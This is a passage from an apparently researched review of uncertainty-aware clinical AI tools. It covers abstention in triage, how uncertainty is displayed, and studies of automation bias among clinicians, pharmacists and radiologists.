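| Asked when no facts remained | Not applicable | 25 |

Adding the option to ask turned 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses into correct diagnoses or deferrals. It also lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses, although Qwen gained some correct ones in other cases.

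When Qwen had the option to ask for another fact, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28 in the 150 cases with hidden evidence, where a question could help. The rise may be chance, but these cases give no evidence that asking made Qwen safer. In the 50 cases with all the evidence available, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2. But in 25 of those cases Qwen asked for another fact when none remained, so it probably avoided many errors by giving no answer.

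The test was also harder than triage in one way, because the nurse doesn't need a diagnosis. She can place the breathless man at level 2 without knowing whether he has asthma or pneumonia. In real use, ordinary software could prevent some of Qwen's mistakes by checking which facts are missing and removing the option to ask when none are. It could also drop any question whose possible answers would all lead to the same decision.

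A tool that asks a question also needs a rule for what to do until the answer arrives. For example, the Manchester risk limit keeps a patient in a higher category while a necessary reading is outstanding.

### When abstention makes the remaining answers worse

Abstaining on the least confident cases should make a tool's remaining answers more accurate, but this depends on the confidence score. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the confidence cut-off for answering never reduces the accuracy of the remaining answers if and only if, at every cut-off, no band of cases below it is more accurate than the cases above it.

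For example, suppose a tool is right about 70% of its low-confidence cases, 90% of its medium-confidence cases and 80% of its high-confidence cases, with equal numbers in each group. If the tool abstains on the low-confidence cases, its accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 80% to 85%. If it also abstains on the medium-confidence cases, its accuracy falls back to 80% and staff have twice as many cases to review.

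Doku argues that abstention usually works when the uncertainty comes from missing data. In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, a model assigned patients to one of 12 care pathways and was right only 34.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 64.3% for the most confident 23% of cases and to 93.0% for the most confident 3%. The model was therefore more often right when it was more confident, but using it only where it was 93% accurate would leave people to handle 97% of the cases. The test also involved routing patients for treatment approval, which is less urgent than emergency triage.

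Abstention was less reliable when conditions had changed. Doku trained a model on older film ratings and tested it on newer ones, using the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. Doku attributes this to people with long rating histories looking predictable even though their tastes had changed.

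Resetting the cut-offs using recent ratings did not help, because the score still ranked the wrong predictions as reliable. Disagreement between five models was a better measure of reliability. Dropping the 25% of predictions on which the models disagreed most reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

These are small differences in a single set of film ratings, so they are weak evidence about hospitals. The same problem could still occur in triage. A tool might have records of thousands of past patients like the breathless man, all seen before a new virus began to spread. The large count would make its estimate look reliable even though it was out of date.

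*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, in which the results did not affect care. The cases differed enough from the earlier data that the software needed new thresholds. New thresholds can be enough if the software still ranks patients well, but they can't correct a ranking that has become unreliable.

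A hospital can look for this problem by grouping recent cases by the tool's confidence score and comparing the results. It should compare average harm as well as accuracy. Suppose a missed emergency counts as 20 units of harm and a needless escalation as 1, and a tool answers 1,000 cases with 10 missed emergencies and 90 needless escalations. If a higher confidence cut-off leaves 500 answered cases with the same 10 missed emergencies and only 10 needless escalations, accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. But the average harm per answered case also rises, from 0.29 to 0.42, because the missed emergencies all have confidence scores above the new cut-off.

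### What happens to the cases without an answer

A tool can safely abstain when a person will fully assess the case anyway. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes one example, the PRAIM study, which included more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme. The software labelled mammograms as normal when it was confident that they were and, as a safety net, flagged those it was confident were suspicious. It gave no prediction for the rest.

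Women whose mammograms had no label still had the programme's usual double reading, in which two radiologists examine the images. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review that summarises the study, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than in the control group, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. They also called back a smaller share of women for further tests. These figures cover the whole arrangement, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from withholding uncertain predictions.

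A triage tool could abstain in the same way if the nurse fully assessed every patient herself. Abstaining would be much less safe if staff had started to rely on alerts to decide whom to assess, because a patient without an alert might then get no assessment.

Eye clinics in Thailand used a more cautious default. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a partnership with the country's Ministry of Public Health to study software that checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics and found that local conditions affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work.

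In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred because of diabetic eye disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. The combined figure doesn't show how many referrals were due to unreadable images alone.

Referring patients with poor images guards against missed disease. A poor image may itself be a warning sign, since a cataract can both blur the photograph and reduce the patient's sight. But a referral takes up a specialist's time and means another appointment for the patient, perhaps with a long journey and a day's lost pay.

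Taking another photograph first could avoid many of these referrals. Suppose 100 patients have unreadable images and 10 of them have eye disease. Referring everyone finds all 10 but sends 90 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Now suppose a second photograph is readable for 60 of the 100, including 6 of those with disease. If the software reads those images correctly, 54 people can go home and the clinic refers the other 46, including all 10 with eye disease.

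## How people respond when a tool admits doubt

The earlier calculation showed that sending the breathless man to a senior nurse was worthwhile, assuming she would judge him as well as she would have without the tool. Most tests of abstention make the same assumption. Researchers collect people's unaided decisions and the model's predictions, then simulate the partnership by using the person's decision wherever the model would have abstained, so participants never see a message that the tool is unsure.

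### "The model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them hospital doctors. The clinicians read written case descriptions based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe form of breathlessness. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the correct diagnoses.

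Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without a tool. For the other six, a model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning the patient probably had it. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones, along with the usual scores for the other conditions.

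The results for the conditions with harmful predictions were:

| | No tool | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment but did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows don't combine exactly.)

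Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its level without the tool, but it did not reduce missed treatment. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 31 when working alone and 42 after seeing the message. That rise was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

The evidence on diagnosis is weaker. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but their current paper concentrates on treatment. An earlier version reported accuracy of 66% without the tool, 56% with the wrong predictions shown and 64% with them hidden. Clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses after the message, compared with 39% when they worked without the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

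Whether hiding the predictions was worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed treatment does compared with an unneeded one. Consider 100 patients who need a treatment and 100 who don't. If both errors count equally, the total harm is 71 without the tool, 96 with wrong predictions shown and 83 with them hidden. If a missed treatment counts 20 times as much, the totals are 660, 875 and 881, so hiding the predictions gains nothing. A ratio of 20 to 1 is probably too high here, since all three treatments have side effects, but Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may be the worse error in respiratory failure.

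The researchers used an idealised method to choose which predictions to hide. They relied on the known diagnoses, and about nine in ten of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real tool would not have the diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some harmful ones. Hiding correct predictions would take away useful help, because clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 77% to at least 81% when they saw accurate ones. But because the experiment used the idealised method, poor choices about what to hide can't explain the extra missed treatments.

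### Was silence read as "no"?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. To try to prevent this, the researchers had clinicians tick a box before continuing to confirm that a deferring model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians may not have kept this in mind for the next six cases.

Another suggested explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes easily to mind. If the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, a clinician may prescribe diuretics without considering antibiotics.

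Under either explanation, clinicians should also have given fewer unneeded treatments for the hidden conditions, but the rate was 41% after the message and 40% without the tool. The rate fell from 36% to 28% among physician assistants and nurse practitioners but rose from 40% to 43% among physicians. All these estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out either explanation.

The order of the cases may also have contributed to the rise in missed treatment from 31%. Every clinician first treated patients without the tool, and only the comparison between showing and hiding predictions was randomised. Missed treatment hardly differed between those two groups, at 41% and 42%. Some of the rise could therefore come from tiredness or from having any tool on the screen. A third group that treated all nine patients without the tool would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of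 the message.

Hiding all three predictions for a patient would test the availability explanation, because there would be no other score to draw attention. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task that hid either all of the predictions or none. Deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions in that experiment, which is consistent with availability bias, but the task was too different to settle the question.

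Familiarity with such tools may matter too. Missed treatment rose from 30% without the tool to 43% after the message among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

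The message did not make the cases seem much harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average difficulty rating was 1.17 without the tool and 1.27 with predictions hidden. This 0.1-point difference is weak evidence that clinicians slowed down and looked again, if that is what they are supposed to do when a tool abstains.

In the experiment, which did not involve triage, missed treatment rose by about a third. As a rough check, suppose a deferral message had the same effect on the senior nurse assessing the breathless man. Her rate of missed emergencies would rise from 10% to 13.5%, and the expected loss from handing him over to her would rise from 0.59 to 0.66. That is still below the 0.90 for giving him a bed by default, but it strengthens the case for taking the oxygen reading, which has an expected loss of 0.52.

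### Pharmacists checking pills

A tool can also show its prediction and how uncertain that prediction is. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested this in a randomised trial of 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph of the correct drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles with a tool's help and 100 without.

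Fifteen pharmacists saw marks showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a bar chart of the probabilities from repeated runs of the model. The model's actual accuracy was about 98%, but the researchers chose images that lowered it to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each kind of advice.

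| Tool's advice | No help | Marks only | Marks and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly advised rejecting a misfilled bottle | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Correctly advised accepting a good bottle | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly advised accepting a misfilled bottle | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly advised rejecting a good bottle | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures without help repeat because there was no advice to divide them by.)

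On three kinds of bottle, pharmacists who saw the confidence chart did better than those who saw marks alone. They did worse on the most common kind, good bottles that the tool advised accepting. Overall, they were right 93.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% for those who saw marks alone. Both groups did better than pharmacists without help, who were right 91.3% of the time.

The chart made pharmacists more cautious. Of every 100 bottles, pharmacists who saw it accepted about 1.2 misfilled ones, compared with 2.3 for those who saw only marks, but they rejected 5.7 good ones instead of 3.5. They made about two extra needless rejections for each additional misfilled bottle they caught, which is worthwhile if a rejection only means that somebody checks the bottle again.

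The trade-off would be worse in a real pharmacy, because far fewer than 24 in 100 bottles are misfilled. Suppose 10 in 1,000 are misfilled and the tool's advice is always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, those with the chart would catch about 0.4 more misfilled bottles per 1,000 and needlessly reject about 50 more good ones. The trade-off could still be worthwhile if a second check takes a few seconds, but not if it delays the patient until the next day.

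Lester and colleagues describe stated confidence as a safeguard against bad advice to accept a misfilled bottle. The evidence is thin, because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. The scores of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct answers out of 30. The result for correct advice to reject is firmer because each group gave 330 answers.

The researchers suggest that the chart raised a general doubt about the tool, which made pharmacists act more conservatively. But when the tool wrongly advised rejecting a good bottle, pharmacists who saw the chart rejected it less often than those who didn't, so general caution can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also report that stated uncertainty increased pharmacists' trust in the tool. A warning meant to prompt caution may therefore make the tool seem more reliable.

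Pharmacists with the chart were also faster, which is surprising because they had more to look at. Their average times for the four kinds of advice ranged from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds, compared with 5.1 to 9.3 seconds for those with marks only. However, the pharmacists with the chart were about seven years younger on average, so the chart may not be why they were faster.

### Percentages, ranges, words and colours

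Most clinical tools in use show a single probability, such as 74%, and few give a range around it. It is often also unclear what the probability refers to. For the breathless man, "10%" might be the chance that he needs treatment within the hour, that a doctor admits him, or that he enters intensive care this week, and each would justify a different response.

The same estimate can appear in several other ways:

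| Format | What the nurse might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 10% risk | She may not know what the risk refers to |
| Frequency | Of 100 men like him, 10 need urgent treatment | She may not know who counts as "like him" |
| Interval | 10% (8% to 12%) | It can be narrow when a vital reading is missing |
| Words | Urgent illness unlikely | Readers attach different numbers to the words |
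| Colour | Amber | It hides how close he is to the threshold |

Stating a risk as a frequency takes a full sentence, which forces the writer to define the outcome. QRISK3, a British calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, gives a percentage and a sentence about how many people in a crowd of 100 would be affected. It is less clear whether frequencies lead to better decisions. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, describe the evidence that frequencies work better than percentages as inconclusive.

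In their own experiment, 104 people, about half of them students, answered customers' e-mails about a Wi-Fi adapter by choosing from eight prepared replies. To compare decimals with traffic lights, a tool ranked the replies and marked each with one or the other. It ranked the correct reply first for eight of the ten e-mails. For the other two, it ranked the correct reply second and marked its first choice with a yellow light or a decimal below 0.80.

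On those two e-mails, the formats had opposite effects:

| Scores for the tool's top two replies | Lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Markus and colleagues think that the red light discouraged people from choosing the correct reply to the first e-mail. For the second, two yellow lights marked the replies as equally plausible, so people had to compare the texts themselves, while the decimals still scored one reply higher. The lights worked there much like a prediction set with two members. Across all ten e-mails, people chose correctly 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights, and the two groups reported similar mental effort. The e-mails also differed in difficulty and came in a fixed order, so results from two of them can't establish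 which format is better.

Much depends on where the boundary between two colours falls. If amber covers risks from 2% to 20%, a man at 3% and a man at 19% look alike, though only the second is above the 4.8% threshold for escalation. In departments that use the Manchester system, red already means immediate care, so a nurse could easily take a red light for "low confidence" to mean that the patient is in danger, or a green one for "high confidence" to mean that he can wait.

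*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which hedged wording made users less confident and less likely to accept an AI system's answers, but no more accurate. They accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. If a triage tool had the same effect, nurses would ignore good advice about as readily as bad advice.

A tool's stated doubt can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In a small test with 16 participants, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the design did not display uncertainty. On other screens in the same study, less confident people accepted more of the AI's suggestions. If both patterns held at a triage desk, a vague warning could make a nurse doubt her own judgement and rely on the tool more. This is only a possibility,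 because the two patterns came from different tasks.

Few studies have tested any format for expressing uncertainty with clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 health professionals making decisions with AI. Only two tested the effect of stating how certain the AI was. In one, diagnostic performance improved overall but fell when the AI expressed high certainty, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. Marking some cases as uncertain may therefore make the unmarked ones look safer than they are.

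*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* (NCT07457840), a registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), should provide better evidence on intervals. UCSF plans to give 100 clinicians eight vignettes of patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The clinicians will estimate the chance of five possible diagnoses, see an AI prediction and then revise their estimates. Half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading, and only some will include a 95% interval.

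The trial will also test a way of combining the clinician's estimate with the tool's. Suppose a doctor gives the breathless man a 10% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the tool's result is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The tool would show 31% to this doctor and about 63% to one who started at 30%.

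UCSF lists the trial as not yet accepting participants and gives no results. The trial will test whether clinicians notice a warning only if the intervals attached to the misleading predictions are wide. With narrow intervals, it will be closer to a test of how clinicians respond to a tool that is wrong but indicates little uncertainty, and the interval could make the wrong prediction more convincing.

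### When every case carries a warning

A warning is useful only if patients who have one differ from patients who don't. Suppose 1,000 patients include 30 emergencies, and two tools attach warnings to different numbers of them:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a warning | 700 | 60 |
| Emergencies among them | 24 (3.4%) | 12 (20%) |
| Patients without a warning | 300 | 940 |
| Emergencies among them | 6 (2.0%) | 18 (1.9%) |

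With Tool A, a patient's risk is below the 4.8% threshold whether or not he has a warning, so a nurse who knows nothing else about him has no reason to act on a warning. If each warning takes 30 seconds to read, she and her colleagues will spend nearly six hours reading them, and it would be reasonable for them to stop. Tool B's warnings take half an hour to read and identify patients who should be escalated. Nurses still have to assess everyone else normally, because 18 of the emergencies have no warning.

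Some of the conformal tools described earlier would behave like Tool A, because they gave no single answer for most cases. A nurse who saw "uncertain" that often would learn little from the label about any particular patient.

Experience with a tool probably makes this worse. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that whether users accept an AI system's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence the system states. By the same logic, a nurse who has followed up 20 warnings and found nothing would be likely to skip the next. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) also warns that clinicians may ignore information about uncertainty if it is complex, inconsistent or poorly suited to their work, and treat the output as either correct or incorrect.

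It is hard to say how quickly this happens in hospitals. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one followed clinicians' decisions with AI over time, and only two took place in real clinical settings. A 20-minute vignette study can show how people respond to their first few warnings, but not how they respond after hundreds of them.

### The reason and the next step

A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" does not learn why the model has no answer or what to do, other than decide alone. The clinician may well be unsure about the same patients. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which stated confidence did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. Handing such a case back to the same person with the same information is unlikely to help.

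Giving a reason for the tool's doubt may have little effect on its own. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78 with the uncertainty explanation, 5.70 with the verdict explanation and 5.78 with neither. The explanations also made no clear difference to how much people said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high, so they did notice it.

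These were people's own reports, which may not match what they did. Still, the result is not very surprising, because knowing why a tool is uncertain changes a decision only if there is something to do about it. At a triage desk there often is, and it depends on the reason:

| Reason for the doubt | Next step for the nurse |
|---|---|
| A reading is missing | Take it |
| Two readings disagree | Repeat the measurement |
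| The tool was built on few patients like this one | Ignore the estimate and call a senior nurse |
| The data are complete but the risk is near the threshold | Reassess at a fixed time |

For the breathless man, the message might read: "No oxygen reading. Measure it now. Keep him at level 2 until you have the result." The nurse doesn't need to interpret a probability, and she knows which triage level to use while she finds a sensor. If the tool can estimate his risk for each result, it could add that the risk would be 40% with a low reading and 2.5% with a normal one, so she can see why the measurement is worth a minute.

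An instruction may also have more effect than a description. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed with an AI more often when it gave instructions than when it gave only information. This is a danger when the instruction is to send a patient home, but much less so when it is to take a measurement, because an unnecessary measurement takes a minute and still gives the nurse a result she or he can use.

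None of the experiments described here tested a message of this kind at a triage desk, so a hospital that adopts one should use the tool's log and patients' charts to track how often nurses take the missing reading within, say, five minutes of the warning, and how often the result changes the triage level. If nurses usually take the reading but it almost never changes the triage level, the tool is issuing warnings too often. If they rarely take it, the hospital should find out whether they have stopped reading the warnings or don't have a working oximeter available.

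## Why users follow wrong advice and what reduces it

The tool can warn users only about problems it detects. In the earlier example, it gives no warning that the breathless man's chart contains a neighbouring patient's oxygen reading of 97%. It estimates his risk at 2.5% and recommends that he wait, but the triage nurse can see that his lips are blue. If she leaves him in the queue because of the recommendation, she is showing automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

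### When reliance is reasonable

Following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable. If a tool is right for 95% of patients, a nurse is right for 85%, and she can't tell which patients the tool gets wrong, she will do best by following it every time, including when it is wrong. We therefore can't tell from how often people follow wrong advice whether they are biased or sensible, unless we also know what other evidence they had.

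The nurse can also see that the breathless man's lips are blue. Suppose blue lips are ten times as common among emergencies as among other patients, and the tool did not take them into account. His odds of being an emergency rise from 2.5:97.5 to 25:97.5, a risk of about 20%. She can fully accept the tool's estimate and still conclude that he needs a bed. If she had noticed only a weak sign, one and a half times as common among emergencies, his risk would be 3.7% and he could wait.

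People also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores so little. A remedy for automation bias could easily make people use good advice even less, so evaluations have to measure how people respond to correct advice as well as wrong advice.

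### Advice first, then less searching

Automation bias often develops when advice arrives before the person has formed a view. The person then looks less hard for evidence against the advice, and responsibility for the decision seems to pass to the tool.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of an experiment led by Orson Xu, reports that even experienced doctors deferred more to an AI tool when they saw its answer before making their own judgement. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with a tool that explained its answers. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, but they deferred most when they saw its answer first and an explanation came with it. Members of the public also deferred more when they saw the answer first. The account doesn't give the size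 of this effect.

Eye-tracking gives the most direct evidence that people search less. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' eyes also settled on these cancers less often and for less time. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors and tested only ten readers, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, a missing mark on a mammogram resembles a missing alert at a triage desk, and clinicians in the deferral experiment also missed more treatments when the tool withheld its prediction.

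The evidence on responsibility comes mostly from self-reports. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked physicians about a planned decision-support tool for treating injured children. The physicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if the hospital kept a record of it. A surgical resident who later tried a simulated version wrote, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says".

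Users may follow a tool's wrong advice partly because they tend to defer to advice in general. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known figures on automation bias in medicine come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

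| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct across all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

The suggestions were correct 70% of the time, so the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by copying every one. These groups followed most of the wrong suggestions, but they also gave a wrong rating for about a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion. Telling them to trust the system less would probably not have helped much, because they needed a way to tell which suggestions to trust.

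According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The AI's error rate of 30% was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

A wrong rating does not always change a patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, treats BI-RADS 1 and 2 as one benign group and 4 and 5 as one malignant group, because ratings within a group lead to similar management. The study also counts an answer as automation bias only if the answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This measures automation bias better than counting all wrong answers, some of which people would have given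 without any advice.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans both ways. The AI marked possible aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, and some of its marks were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

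Experience therefore seems to have given full protection in one study and only partial protection in the other. This may be because a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly what to check, whereas a suggested rating does not. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI helps more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, although no study has tested it directly. At the triage desk, "level 4" alone is hard to check. "Level 4, based on an oxygen reading of 97%" gives the nurse a number she can compare with the man's blue lips and measure again.

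### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six vignettes and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

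Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

The average includes three vignettes in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors in the other three did not affect results on these, the loss on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points.

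The physicians were free to ignore the model's recommendations and had been taught to question them, but this did not prevent the loss. The course may still have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### Doctors who did not learn from their patients

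*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether users notice a tool's mistakes when they see the outcomes, with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

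The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
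| Working drug: share of patients given it | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients given it | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, so they saw only about three such patients who went without it and could learn little about how often this group recovers untreated. In the other group, about 17 patients got the drug and 13 did not, and the average rating of 51 was almost exactly right.

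A shortage of untreated patients can't also explain the second experiment, where about 11 of the patients labelled less sensitive got the useless drug and 19 did not. Patients were equally likely to recover with or without the drug, yet the physicians rated it at 47. They might have overrated it even without any AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. The effect of the labels is the 20-point gap between the two groups.

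Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI system was validated or experimental. That could justify giving the drug according to the labels at first, but it is a weaker defence of the final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. The physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought the system was did not predict how closely they followed its labels.

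Triage staff usually get little feedback on their decisions. A nurse seldom learns what happened to a patient she left in the queue, and never learns what would have happened if she had escalated the patient. A hospital therefore can't rely on its nurses to discover that a tool is underestimating risk, and has to compare the tool's advice with patients' outcomes itself.

### Rating survival under time pressure

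In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly advice moves doctors who have to decide quickly. They gave 32 physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients and four hours to assess them all. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then gave a second one. The researchers calculated

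weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a physician starts with an estimate of 60%, sees advice of 30% and moves to 50%, the weight given to the advice is 10/30, or 0.33. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the physician adopted it completely.

The median weight physicians gave the advice was 0.33. In 30% of cases they did not move towards it at all, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway. They rated their trust in the software at only 4 out of 10, so a hospital can't assume that sceptical staff are unaffected. The weight stayed about the same even as the median time per patient fell from 198 seconds at the start to 152 at the end.

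The median shift was only 4 percentage points, but physicians were much more likely to choose intensive care for patients with higher survival estimates. In the study's statistical model, even a 4-point rise would increase a borderline patient's chance of admission to intensive care from 50% to about 64%.

Moving an estimate toward the software's advice isn't by itself evidence of automation bias. If the physician and the software were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, the physician should move halfway to the software's estimate every time, and most moved less than that. Laxar and colleagues measured how far the advice moved the estimates, not whether it made them more accurate.

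### Explanations

The Vienna results give little support for explaining recommendations as a way to stop users from following wrong advice. Laxar and colleagues showed physicians the same survival estimates with and without an explanation. The median weight physicians gave the estimates was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When later asked to recall how much they had trusted each version, the physicians gave a median of 7 out of 10 with explanations and 4 without. Some of the factors in the explanation were fictional and their importance was random, so the extra trust had no sound basis.

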